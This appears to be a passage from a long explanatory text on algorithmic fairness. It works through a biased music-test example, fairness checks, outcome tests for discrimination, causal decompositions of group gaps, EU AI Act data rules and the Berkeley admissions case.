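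A separate body of law governs whether a developer may hold sensitive data at all. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, from July 27, 2026. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation may not pass the data on, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

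These conditions suit an audit or the training of a corrected model better than a predictor that asks every future applicant for their ethnicity. Gender is not one of the special categories, so the college would not need this permission to record it. The permission covers only data protection. Equality law determines whether the college may give two people with the same score different predictions.

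### Training with the attribute and then averaging it out

Given these restrictions, an attractive compromise is to train the model on the attribute but not use anyone's attribute to make predictions. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed such a method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. In the linear case, the developer fits a regression on X and A, then replaces each person's A with the population average. Pope and Sydnor recommend the method for eliminating proxy effects while losing less accuracy than a ban on every contentious variable would.

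Lindholm and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for insurance, where Y is a policyholder's claims. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) sets out their three kinds of price. With sums over the values of the attribute a, they are:

Best-estimate price = E(Y | x, a)

Unawareness price = E(Y | x) = Σ E(Y | x, a) × P(a | x)

Discrimination-free price = Σ E(Y | x, a) × P*(a)

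The best-estimate price is the most accurate, but it uses the attribute directly. The unawareness price omits the attribute, but its weights P(a | x) amount to guessing it from the other inputs, so *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) concludes that unawareness still discriminates indirectly. The discrimination-free price replaces these weights with a distribution P*(a) that is the same for everyone. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), P*(a) is typically each group's share of the population, and the discrimination-free price equals the unawareness price when Y is independent of the attribute given X.

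The method works for a pure proxy, where X predicts Y only because both depend on A. Suppose X = A + E and Y = A + F, where E and F are independent random errors with variance 1. The best linear model trained on X alone is Ŷ = 0.5X. Its average predictions are 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, a gap of 1. When gender is added as a second input, X provides no further information about Y, so its coefficient falls to zero and the model becomes Ŷ = A. Replacing A with its average of zero then gives everyone the same prediction, which removes the gap. In Prince's example, shopping at the men's clothing store would no longer affect a customer's premium, because it had only indicated the customer's sex.

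### Why averaging out backfires in the music degree

The same procedure makes the music degree worse. With both inputs, the trained model is

Ŷ = X − 0.5A

The average of A is zero, so averaging gender out leaves

Ŷ = X = 0.5A + M

The average prediction is now 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women. The gap is 1.0 and the average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.8 and 0.20 for a model trained without gender. Another choice of P* would not narrow the gap, because in this linear model it raises or lowers every prediction by the same amount.

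For any nonzero α, β and γ, the coefficient on X is γ/β after averaging out and γβ/(α² + β²) for the model trained on X alone. The gap is the coefficient multiplied by the difference in average initial scores, so the ratio of the two gaps is

(γ/β) ÷ (γβ/(α² + β²)) = 1 + α²/β²

The squared errors are α²γ²/β² and α²γ²/(α² + β²). Averaging out widens the gap and increases the squared error by the same factor, which is always greater than 1. The table shows the results for β = γ = 1.

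| Examiners' bias α | Gap, X only | Gap, averaged out | Error, X only | Error, averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

At α = 1, the averaged-out model is no more accurate than predicting zero for everyone, and at α = 2 it is much less accurate. Averaging out has a negligible effect when the bias is small. At α = 0.1, both figures rise by 1%. In the yes-or-no version of the test, where the examiners fail one in ten high-aptitude women, averaging out raises the gap from 0.0405 to 0.0406.

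The guess about gender that makes unawareness objectionable in insurance works in women's favour here. A model without gender has to replace A in the formula X − 0.5A with an estimate from X. High scorers are more likely to be men, and the best linear estimate of A is 0.4X, so the model predicts

X − 0.5 × 0.4X = 0.8X

It marks down high scores because they probably contain the men's bonus, and marks up low scores because they probably contain the women's penalty. This partly corrects the examiners' bias. Averaging out gender removes both this partial correction and the full correction that gender had provided, but it keeps the full weight on the score, which only made sense with the full correction.

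The formula for the discrimination-free price has the same form as the one for the effect of exercise on heart health, with the attribute in place of age. If A is the only common cause of X and Y, the formula gives the effect that changing X would have on Y. For a pure proxy, that effect is zero, and so is the coefficient. In the music degree, changing a student's initial score would not affect the final score either, but the formula gives a coefficient of 1. This is because the common cause of the two scores is aptitude, not gender, and the formula does not hold aptitude fixed.

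How much this matters depends on what the organisation does with the predictions. If the college gives scholarships to the top half, 69% of men and 31% of women get one with either Ŷ = 0.8X or Ŷ = X, because both rank students by their initial score. But an insurer charges people according to the predicted value itself. If one unit of predicted claims adds €100 to a premium, the average surcharge for the group that prefers red cars rises from €80 to €100, although its members have no more accidents than anyone else.

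As one possible remedy for proxy discrimination, Prince and Schwarcz similarly suggest that the law could require firms to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. For the initial music score, that would be its predictive power within each gender, a coefficient of 1. Such a rule would help women if X were a pure proxy for gender and harm them if X were a biased test, so a regulator would need to know which graph applies before imposing the rule.

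### Changing the test, the score or the training objective

The table compares the college's other options in the linear version of the example, with α = 0.5 and β = γ = 1.

| Method | Needs past students' gender | Needs new students' gender | Gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial score only | No | No | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Initial score and gender | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with gender, then averaged out | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.25 |
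| Repaired initial test | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Fair but less precise replacement test | No | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| Initial score corrected for a known bias | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity, initial score only | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |

To repair the test, the college could have students play behind a screen, or have examiners mark recordings without names. If this removes the bias, the arrow A → X disappears and the model no longer needs gender. The college must know what causes the bias, but not how large it is. It has to pay for the new procedure, and it can't train a new model until students who took the repaired test finish their degrees. Until then, it can use the old model, which predicts 0.8M when applied to fair scores with an average of zero. This prediction has no gap and an error of only 0.04.

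Repair is also the option with the least legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel lists blind auditions among the selection procedures it presumes to be job-related. Under *Ricci*, employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. The legal risk comes from discarding results afterwards because of who passed. The office also objects to neutral measures meant to alter racial balance, so an employer would do better to justify the change by showing that the old test mismeasured ability.

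A replacement test may be fair but less precise. Suppose it measures aptitude plus a random error with variance 1. The best linear prediction is then half the new score, with no gap and a squared error of 0.5. The college's predictions become less accurate, and some able students of both genders lose scholarships to luckier ones. An American employer could reject this alternative under the office's reading, because it does not serve the purpose equally well. Keeping both tests would reduce the error to 0.17, but a gap of 0.67 would remain. The model would give the biased score four times the weight of the fair one.

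Correcting the initial score means giving the model X − αA in place of X, which recovers aptitude exactly if the college knows α. To estimate α, the college could have independent examiners re-mark a sample of recordings without knowing who played. An error in the estimate disadvantages one group or the other. If the college set α at 0.75 instead of 0.5 and trained the model on the result, it would create a gap of 0.47 in women's favour.

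A simpler way is to subtract each gender's average score, but this assumes that women and men have the same average aptitude. If they do not, the subtraction removes a real difference along with the bias. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* attributes an impasse in fairness research to the difficulty of separating explainable variation from discrimination.

Correcting a new student's score requires knowing their gender, so making the correction at an earlier step does not avoid the legal conflict. The 1991 Act specifically prohibits this adjustment for employment tests. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm also requires the attribute, because it uses a person's inputs and attribute to infer their hidden variables. Correcting only past students' scores would not solve the problem either. The model would learn a coefficient of 1 from the corrected scores, and the college would apply it to new students'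 biased scores. The predictions would be Ŷ = X, the same as with averaging out.

Imposing demographic parity during training requires the least knowledge of the graph. The developer penalises or forbids any difference between the groups' predictions. This requires data on past students' gender but no estimate of the examiners' bias. If the model may also use gender to make predictions, parity does not reduce accuracy in the music degree example, because the most accurate predictor already satisfies it. If the model may use only the initial score, any model that gives higher predictions for higher scores will favour men on average. A linear model can then satisfy parity only by ignoring the score and predicting zero for everyone.

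The college would have to award its scholarships by lottery. If it had enough for half the students, the share of women who got one would rise from 31% to 50%. The most able women would be worse off, because those with an aptitude above 0.5 were certain of a scholarship under the biased model and would now have an even chance.

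## Which statistical checks reveal the bias

A college will look for a remedy only if it knows that its initial test is biased, and whether it finds out depends on what it compares. The yes-or-no version of the music test is simple enough to try every check on. We use 4,000 men and 4,000 women and treat the result of the initial test as the prediction, as a model trained with zero-one loss does.

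| Initial test (prediction) | Final test (outcome) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 1,905 | 1,715 |
| Pass | Fail | 195 | 185 |
| Fail | Pass | 95 | 285 |
| Fail | Fail | 1,805 | 1,815 |

Each check compares a different pair of proportions from these counts:

| Check | Proportion compared | Men | Women | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label check | Pass the final test | 50% | 50% | Yes |
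| Demographic parity | Predicted to pass | 52.5% | 47.5% | No |
| Separation | Predicted to pass, among those who finally pass | 95.3% | 85.8% | No |
| Separation | Predicted to pass, among those who finally fail | 9.8% | 9.3% | No |
| Sufficiency | Finally pass, among those predicted to pass | 90.7% | 90.3% | No |
| Sufficiency | Finally pass, among those predicted to fail | 5.0% | 13.6% | No |

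Every check except the label check reveals the bias. The largest differences between men and women involve students whom the model underrates. It predicted failure for 285 women and 95 men who went on to pass.

Because men and women have equal outcomes but unequal predictions, sufficiency and separation must also fail. If sufficiency held, men and women with the same prediction would do equally well. Men would then do better overall, because more of them are predicted to pass, but they don't. If separation held, predictions would depend only on the actual outcome, so two groups with the same outcomes would get the same predictions.

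Ashurst and colleagues derive an exact relationship between these checks. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent:

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

The left side is the dependence on gender that the model adds, and the right side is the violation of separation minus the violation of sufficiency. In the music test, this gives 0.0018 − 0 = 0.0099 − 0.0081. When the label check is satisfied, I(Y; A) is zero, so a model that satisfies separation must also satisfy demographic parity and sufficiency.

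The other two criteria are weaker. With yes-or-no predictions, sufficiency holds exactly in the hiring example even though the gap in predictions is 0.6. Demographic parity can miss a biased test whose errors balance out. If the first examiners passed 15% of low-aptitude women instead of 5%, 52.5% of each sex would pass the initial test. Both the label check and demographic parity would be satisfied, even though the test would still fail one in ten high-aptitude women and no high-aptitude men.

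### Why a check on the data is misleading

An auditor who examines only the training data will naturally look for bias in the label, the column the model learns to predict. This makes sense when the recorded outcome may be biased, as with reoffending. In the music degree example, the bias is in an input, so a label check at the 5% significance level would flag bias in only about 5% of samples, however large the samples were.

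The result is also easy to misread as a guarantee about the predictions, especially if gender is not an input. An auditor therefore has to check the predictions themselves, using the cut-off the college will apply.

Such an audit does not require access to the model's inputs, because demographic parity, separation and sufficiency use only the attribute, the prediction and the outcome. Baer and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". They suggest that these criteria became popular partly because ProPublica had those three variables for COMPAS but not the tool's exact features. However, a failed check does not show where the disparity came from.

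### Comparing people with the same initial score

A second check can detect the problem before anyone trains a model. It compares the final results of men and women who had the same initial score, which tests whether Y ⊥ A | X. If the first examiners were fair, equal scores would mean the same distribution of aptitude in both groups, and therefore the same distribution of final results.

For the yes-or-no test, this comparison gives the same numbers as the sufficiency rows, because the prediction is simply the initial result. The two checks diverge if the college gives the model gender as a second input and uses its probabilities. Sufficiency then holds, since the model has allowed for the bias, but the comparison at equal initial scores still shows that the test is biased. (Separation also still fails. Among students who finally pass, the average prediction is 0.87 for men and 0.79 for women.)

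The check needs to compare outcomes at equal scores, not predictions or decisions. The original model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same initial result, so comparing its decisions among students with equal scores would suggest equal treatment. Statisticians call this included-variable bias, which occurs when the analyst adjusts for a variable that itself carries the discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminate by refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

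How much data the conditional check needs depends on which students it compares. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, a study needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Among students who failed the initial test, the proportions are 0.050 and 0.136, and n is about 180. Among those who passed, they are 0.907 and 0.903, and n is about 66,000. The same formula gives sample sizes for the other checks:

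| Check | Students compared | Number needed of each sex |
|---|---|---|
| Label check | All | No number is enough |
| Demographic parity | All | 1,570 |
| Separation | Those who finally pass | 150 |
| Separation | Those who finally fail | 54,000 |
| Conditional check | Those who failed the initial test | 180 |
| Conditional check | Those who passed the initial test | 66,000 |

The last two rows differ because the biased examiners fail able women who would otherwise have passed. These women are a noticeable share of the women who failed, but their absence barely changes the mix among those who passed.

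To find 180 men and 180 women who failed, the college needs records of about 380 men and 340 women. Collecting them from a degree with 60 students a year would take 12 years. An analyst should also report results separately for those who failed and those who passed, because women do better than men in the first group and slightly worse in the second.

A difference at equal scores does not always mean the test is biased, because other causal graphs can also produce one. Educational testing has long used checks of this kind.

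### When only admitted students have outcomes

In the example so far, every student takes the final test. If the college used the initial test as an entrance exam, students who failed it would never take the final test, and the records would cover only admitted students. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, gives a hiring example with the same problem, in which a candidate's outcome is visible only if the employer hires that candidate.

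Missing outcomes also change the label check. Admission depends on the initial score, so admission is a descendant of the collider X. Analyzing only admitted students therefore opens the path between gender and the final score.

Suppose the college in the linear version admits everyone with an initial score above 0.5. Men then need an aptitude above 0, and women need one above 1. If aptitude follows a bell curve, the college admits 50% of men and 16% of women. The average final score is 0.80 for the admitted men and 1.53 for the admitted women.

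The label check now shows a large gap, with women ahead because they had to be better to get in. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the final test favours women.

In the yes-or-no version, the gap has the opposite sign. Of the admitted students, 90.7% of men and 90.3% of women pass the final test, although the entrance exam discriminates against women here too.

| | Penalty on every woman's score | Test fails one in ten able women |
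|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 50% | 52.5% |
| Women admitted | 16% | 47.5% |
| Final result of admitted men | Average score 0.80 | 90.7% pass |
| Final result of admitted women | Average score 1.53 | 90.3% pass |

The sign of the aptitude gap between admitted women and admitted men depends on how the bias works. A penalty on every woman's score raises the aptitude women need for admission, so the women admitted are a stronger group. The yes-or-no test rejects some able women at random but admits low-aptitude women as often as low-aptitude men, so low-aptitude students make up a slightly larger share of the admitted women than of the admitted men.

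The conditional check still works in the linear version, since at any score above 0.5 women finish exactly one point ahead of men. In the yes-or-no version it becomes almost useless, because the comparison that needed 180 people of each sex is no longer possible and the one that remains needs 66,000.

One solution is to find out what happened to the people who were turned away. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) did this for ICLR, a machine-learning conference that also publishes the submissions it rejects. They took 10,416 papers with borderline reviewer scores and traced about 70% of the rejected ones to later publications. At equal scores, the conference accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. If the conference had held these papers to a higher standard, they should have done better afterwards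 than the other papers, among both the accepted and the rejected. Instead, they received fewer citations in both groups.

Citations are a weaker measure than the final music test, because a famous institution can attract them to a paper of ordinary quality. The graph may therefore need an arrow from A to Y, which the music degree's graph lacks. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues say their result does not rule out bias by the conference.

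Another solution uses differences between decision-makers. New York City assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would have detained. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses this to correct for missing outcomes. It shows that an algorithm discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between groups among people with the same potential outcomes. The separation rows for the music test show such a difference, since 95.3% of the men able to pass the final test passed the initial one, but only 85.8% of the women did. Removing such differences from the inputs eliminated the discrimination in the paper's bail algorithms, and correcting for the missing outcomes also made them more accurate.

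### Outcome tests and the people at the margin

Economists look for discrimination with Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares the results of accepted people across groups. If a bank's black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably required more of black applicants. By the same reasoning, the admitted women's average of 1.53 correctly indicates that the entrance exam held women to a higher standard. The reasoning fails in the yes-or-no version, where the admitted women do slightly worse.

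The best-known objection to the outcome test is that averages can mislead about people who only just qualified. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate this with police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance treat both races alike, but they find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and only 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence.

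The same thing can happen with a fair entrance exam. Suppose the first examiners are unbiased, but women's aptitude has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the admitted women average 1.53, the same as under the biased exam, while the admitted men average 1.14. But under the fair exam, a man and a woman who both score exactly 0.5 have the same aptitude, whereas under the biased exam, the man at the cut-off has an aptitude of 0 and the woman 1.

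Most replies to this objection try to learn about people at the margin. Simoiu and colleagues used 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina to fit a model that jointly estimates each group's search threshold and risk distribution. They found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory, but their estimates depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. Other researchers rely on the near-random assignment of judges, which few colleges or employers could imitate.

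Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, propose a simpler method that needs only each group's acceptance rate and how well its accepted members do. The test indicates discrimination only if a group has both a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes. It assumes that as a person's true chance of success increases, the probability that they belong to a given group either only rises or only falls.

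The argument, set out for a simple case in the paper's 2024 preprint, applies to the music degree as follows. Suppose women do not face a higher bar. If their chances of success are generally better than men's, the college will admit them at least as often. If their chances are generally worse, the women it admits will do no better than the men it admits. So if the college admits women less often than men, but the women it admits do better, women must face a higher bar.

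This method gives the right answer for both linear entrance exams. Under the biased exam, the college admits women less often and the women it admits do better, so the test indicates discrimination. Under the fair exam with more varied women, the college admits 37% of women and 31% of men, so the test is inconclusive. Gaebler and Goel also applied the method to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies. It indicated discrimination in searches against black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on less evidence than black people, which would mean discrimination against white people.

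Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the assumption can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other, which is a concern for music tests. Suppose the college uses the earlier unbiased test, with a reliability of 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, and admits everyone whose expected aptitude, given score and gender, is above −0.5. It will admit 71% of men and 76% of women, with average aptitudes of 0.43 and 0.29. Men have a lower acceptance rate and better outcomes, so the robust test would indicate discrimination against men. But the college applies the same standard to everyone, and the differences arise because the test is less accurate for women.

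Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) show in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that even perfect knowledge of people at the margin would not be enough if the decision-maker also considers things that the researcher cannot see. For example, a judge might use a more lenient cut-off for defendants who would lose their jobs in detention. If more defendants of one race are near that cut-off, the marginal defendants of the two races can differ in risk even though the judge treats the races identically. This can happen even if job loss is unrelated to race. An algorithm with a fixed cut-off on a recorded score avoids this problem because everyone at the margin has the same score. The marginal test is then the same as the conditional check at that score.

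A difference at the margin also does not reveal its cause. According to Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, such a difference can show that a judge does not rank people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. A summary of this work by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago adds that the reason may be mistaken beliefs or systematic errors, not prejudice. For example, admissions staff who trust the scores from the linear entrance exam hold women to a higher standard without knowing it. Gaebler and Goel likewise count a single cut-off on a miscalibrated score as a double standard, whatever the intention.

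The yes-or-no exam contains no such double standard. A college that admits anyone with at least an even chance of passing the final test makes the same decisions whether or not it considers gender. An outcome test detects no bias in the college's decisions because the examiners discriminated when they produced the evidence, and the college then judged that evidence correctly. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) raises a related concern about the courts. It attributes about two-thirds of the gap between white and black defendants' release rates in New York City to discrimination. Outcome tests leave out the part that is statistical discrimination, in which judges use race to predict misconduct.

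## Graphs in which the same checks give the wrong answer

In the music degree, men and women have equal final scores because gender does not affect them, and women get higher final scores than men with the same initial score because the initial test is biased. An auditor who finds the same two results elsewhere cannot assume the same explanations. In other graphs, outcomes can be equal despite direct discrimination, and they can differ between groups at equal scores even though nobody discriminates.

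### Two effects that cancel

Suppose an employer rates its staff. A is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, Q measures qualifications and Y is the rating:

Q = 0.5A + noise
Y = 0.6Q − 0.3A + noise

Members of the group are better qualified by half a point on average, which raises their ratings by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The employer also directly lowers each member's rating by 0.3 compared with an equally qualified colleague outside the group. The two effects cancel, so the average rating is the same in both groups and the label check does not detect the discrimination.

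This balance depends on the exact numbers. If the employer gave qualifications a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the group's average rating would be 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.05 higher than everyone else's. In the music degree example, no change to the strength of any arrow would produce a gap in final scores.

A single set of records cannot distinguish the two cases. If N is the noise in Q, substituting the first equation into the second gives

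Y = 0.6(0.5A + N) − 0.3A + noise = 0.6N + noise

Replacing N with aptitude M gives a music degree in which the first examiners add half a point to one group's scores (X = 0.5A + M) and the final score depends only on aptitude (Y = 0.6M + noise). The records of A, the input and the outcome have the same distribution as in the employer example. Both cases therefore pass the label check, and in both the group does 0.3 worse at equal values of the input. This gap comes from the examiners' added half point in the music degree and from the employer's penalty against the group in the other case.

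The right remedy therefore differs between the two cases. A regression on both inputs gives 0.6 × input − 0.3A in either case, which removes the first examiners' bias for the music degree but exactly reproduces the employer's discrimination. Records from several employers or several years would help distinguish the cases, since two effects are unlikely to stay balanced when their strengths vary.

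### The faithfulness assumption

An analyst who infers from independence that a path is blocked has to assume faithfulness, which rules out such cancellations. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) defines faithfulness to mean that two variables are independent, given some set of others, if and only if no path between them is open given that set. The employer's ratings violate this condition because A and Y are independent even though two open paths connect them.

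An employer who chose the weight on qualifications for unrelated reasons would almost never choose exactly 0.6, but a weight close to 0.6 also makes the gap between groups hard to detect. With a weight of 0.7 and noise of variance 1 in both equations, an analyst would need about 9,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.05. The analyst would need fewer than 200 in each group to detect the direct penalty of 0.3 by comparing people with equal qualifications.

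People can also arrange a cancellation on purpose. An employer that tracks each group's average rating and adjusts its standards until the averages match produces one, whatever its motives. Training also produces a cancellation when the music college gives its model gender as a second input.

Even a comparison of people with equal qualifications or in the same department can miss a direct effect. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Sex and department each take the value 0 or 1, and a fair coin is flipped for each application. Applicants whose sex and department have the same value are admitted on heads, and the others are admitted on tails. Both sexes then have a 50% admission rate in each department, but changing any applicant's sex while keeping the department and coin flip the same would reverse the decision.

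### Splitting a gap into its causes

Different mechanisms can also produce the same gap. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes two colleges where 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the less selective of two departments. One college admits 80% of applicants to that department and 10% to the other, regardless of gender. The other college ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Men's admission rate is 14 percentage points higher than women's at both colleges, although only the second treats men and women differently.

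Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, derived a formula that divides an observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Plečko and Bareinboim extend this approach. In their simplest version, the direct part is the path-specific effect along the arrow A → Y. With subscripts for the value of A to which each variable responds, the three parts are:

Direct part = E[Y₁(D₀)] − E[Y₀]

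Indirect part = E[Y₁] − E[Y₁(D₀)]

Spurious part = the rest of the gap, which comes from common causes of A and Y

The spurious part is zero at both colleges because nothing influences both gender and admission. It can matter for other attributes, as a hypothetical hiring example from Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, illustrates. The sensitive attribute is a past conviction, which 99% of the men and 1% of the women in the data have. The employer's hiring rates are:

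| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |

The employer prefers applicants without convictions, yet overall it hires 5.95% of those with a conviction and 5.15% of those without. Almost everyone with a conviction is a man, and the employer also favours men, which hides the penalty. If convictions were assigned at random to equal numbers of men and women, the employer would hire 3.5% of those with a conviction and 12.5% of those without. A conviction therefore lowers the hiring rate by 9 percentage points, while gender adds 9.8 points to the difference, leaving the observed gap of 0.8 points.

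| Example | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College that admits by department | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| College that admits by gender | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Employer's ratings | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hiring and convictions | 0.008 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Music degree, final score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label check uses only the "Gap" column, so it cannot distinguish the two colleges from each other, or the employer from the music degree.

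Even the direct effect can average out to zero. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a younger woman than a younger man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half of the applicants are younger, so the two effects cancel. Zhang and Bareinboim's measures avoid this by averaging over women and men separately. The women tend to be younger, and on average the start-up would hire them 3.6 points more often if it treated them as men. Separate results for each age group would show the full 20-point difference in each.

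Pan and colleagues apply a similar idea to a model's predictions. They divide the gap in predictions among all the open paths from the attribute to the prediction, including paths through a common cause. Measures of causal effects leave out these common-cause paths. For the music model that uses only the initial score, their method would assign the entire gap of 0.8 to the path A → X → Ŷ.

All these calculations require a graph, and usually data on the variables that confound the comparison. Nabi and Shpitser could correct for gender because the employer had recorded it. They warn that adding more features is not a general solution, partly because some features cannot be measured.

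### False alarms from conditioning

Comparing people within a department can also create a difference that has nothing to do with how the department treats them. Suppose half of all applicants have A = 1 and, independently, half are well prepared (U = 1). People apply to department D if they have A = 1, are well prepared, or both. The college admits 80% of well-prepared applicants and 40% of the others, regardless of A.

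| Group | Preparation | Applies to D? | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | Good | Yes | 80% |
| A = 1 | Poor | Yes | 40% |
| A = 0 | Good | Yes | 80% |
| A = 0 | Poor | No | 40% |

In the whole population, the college admits 60% of each group. Within department D, it admits 60% of the A = 1 group but 80% of the A = 0 group, because every A = 0 applicant there is well prepared. An auditor who compared admission rates within D would report a 20-point penalty that does not exist. Comparing people with equal preparation would show no difference, but the college may have no record of preparation.

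The graph A → D ← U → Y has the same shape as the music-degree graph, and the checks give the same pattern of results. In both graphs, the difference at equal values of the collider indicates an arrow from A into the collider. In the music-degree graph, that arrow represents the examiners' bias, so the checks correctly indicate discrimination. Here it represents only one group's preference for a certain department.

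*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2024) defines bias as an unjustified direct causal effect. By that definition, unfair pressure on people with A = 1 to choose D would be a bias in the choice of department, but not in admissions.

Conditioning can also hide real discrimination. Suppose the college lowers the admission chances of everyone with A = 0 by 20 points. Within D, it then admits 60% of both groups, so comparing them shows no difference. The overall rates, 60% and 40%, would reveal the penalty.

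### The Berkeley admissions data

The best-known comparison of this kind is of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. In 1975, Peter Bickel and colleagues examined the departments one by one and found no significant pattern of discrimination against women. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

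This is a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference in the whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. It is also the usual argument for looking at departments separately. But the statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing applicants within departments is misleading if a hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. His example was an applicant's state of residence, and Bhadane and colleagues add technical skills that a particular department values. The department is then a collider between sex and the hidden factor, as in the toy case.

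The department is both a collider and a cause of the outcome, since departments had different admission rates. Leaving it out mixes any direct discrimination with the effect of women's choices of department, but conditioning on it opens a path through the hidden factor.

Bhadane and colleagues therefore use a test that remains valid when such a factor exists. Economists call a variable an instrument if it influences a treatment but affects the outcome only through that treatment. If the university did not discriminate directly, sex would be an instrument: it would influence the department and affect admission only through it. The data would then have to satisfy the instrumental-variable inequality, which Judea Pearl published in 1995. For every department d,

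max P(D = d, Y = 1 | A = a) + max P(D = d, Y = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1

where each maximum is taken over the values of a, separately for the two terms.

To see why, imagine that everyone applied to department d. Without direct discrimination, the same share of men and women would be admitted, and the rest would be rejected. The people who actually apply to d and get in are among those who would be admitted in this case, so neither sex's rate of applying and getting in can exceed the imagined admission rate. Likewise, neither sex's rate of applying and being rejected can exceed the imagined rejection rate. The two imagined rates add up to 1, so the sum of the two maxima cannot exceed 1.

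In the toy case, the probabilities for department D are:

| | Applies to D and is admitted | Applies to D and is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Larger value | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The larger values add up to exactly 1, so the inequality holds. Outside D, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The test therefore avoids the false alarm that came from comparing admission rates within D.

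The inequality avoids false alarms partly because it is very hard to violate. If a share s of each group applies to a department, the groups' admission rates there must differ by more than 1/s − 1 to violate it. If 80% of each group applies, the difference must exceed 25 percentage points. If half or less of each group applies, no difference in admission rates is large enough to violate the inequality.

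Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequality on data from Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities compatible with the data, and none violated the inequality. They also prove that when the attribute and the outcome each have two values, any data that satisfy the inequality could have come from a process without direct discrimination. Such data could also have come from a process with direct discrimination, so they conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions is "undecidable".

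Their figures also imply that this result was inevitable. In every department, the probabilities that the test adds up for men and women came to less than 0.4, far below the limit of 1. The share of men and the share of women who applied to any one department therefore added up to less than 0.8, so no set of admission decisions could have violated the inequality. The same figures limit the direct effect that sex could have had if everyone had applied to a given department. For each of the six departments, the data are compatible with an advantage of at least 60 percentage points for either sex.

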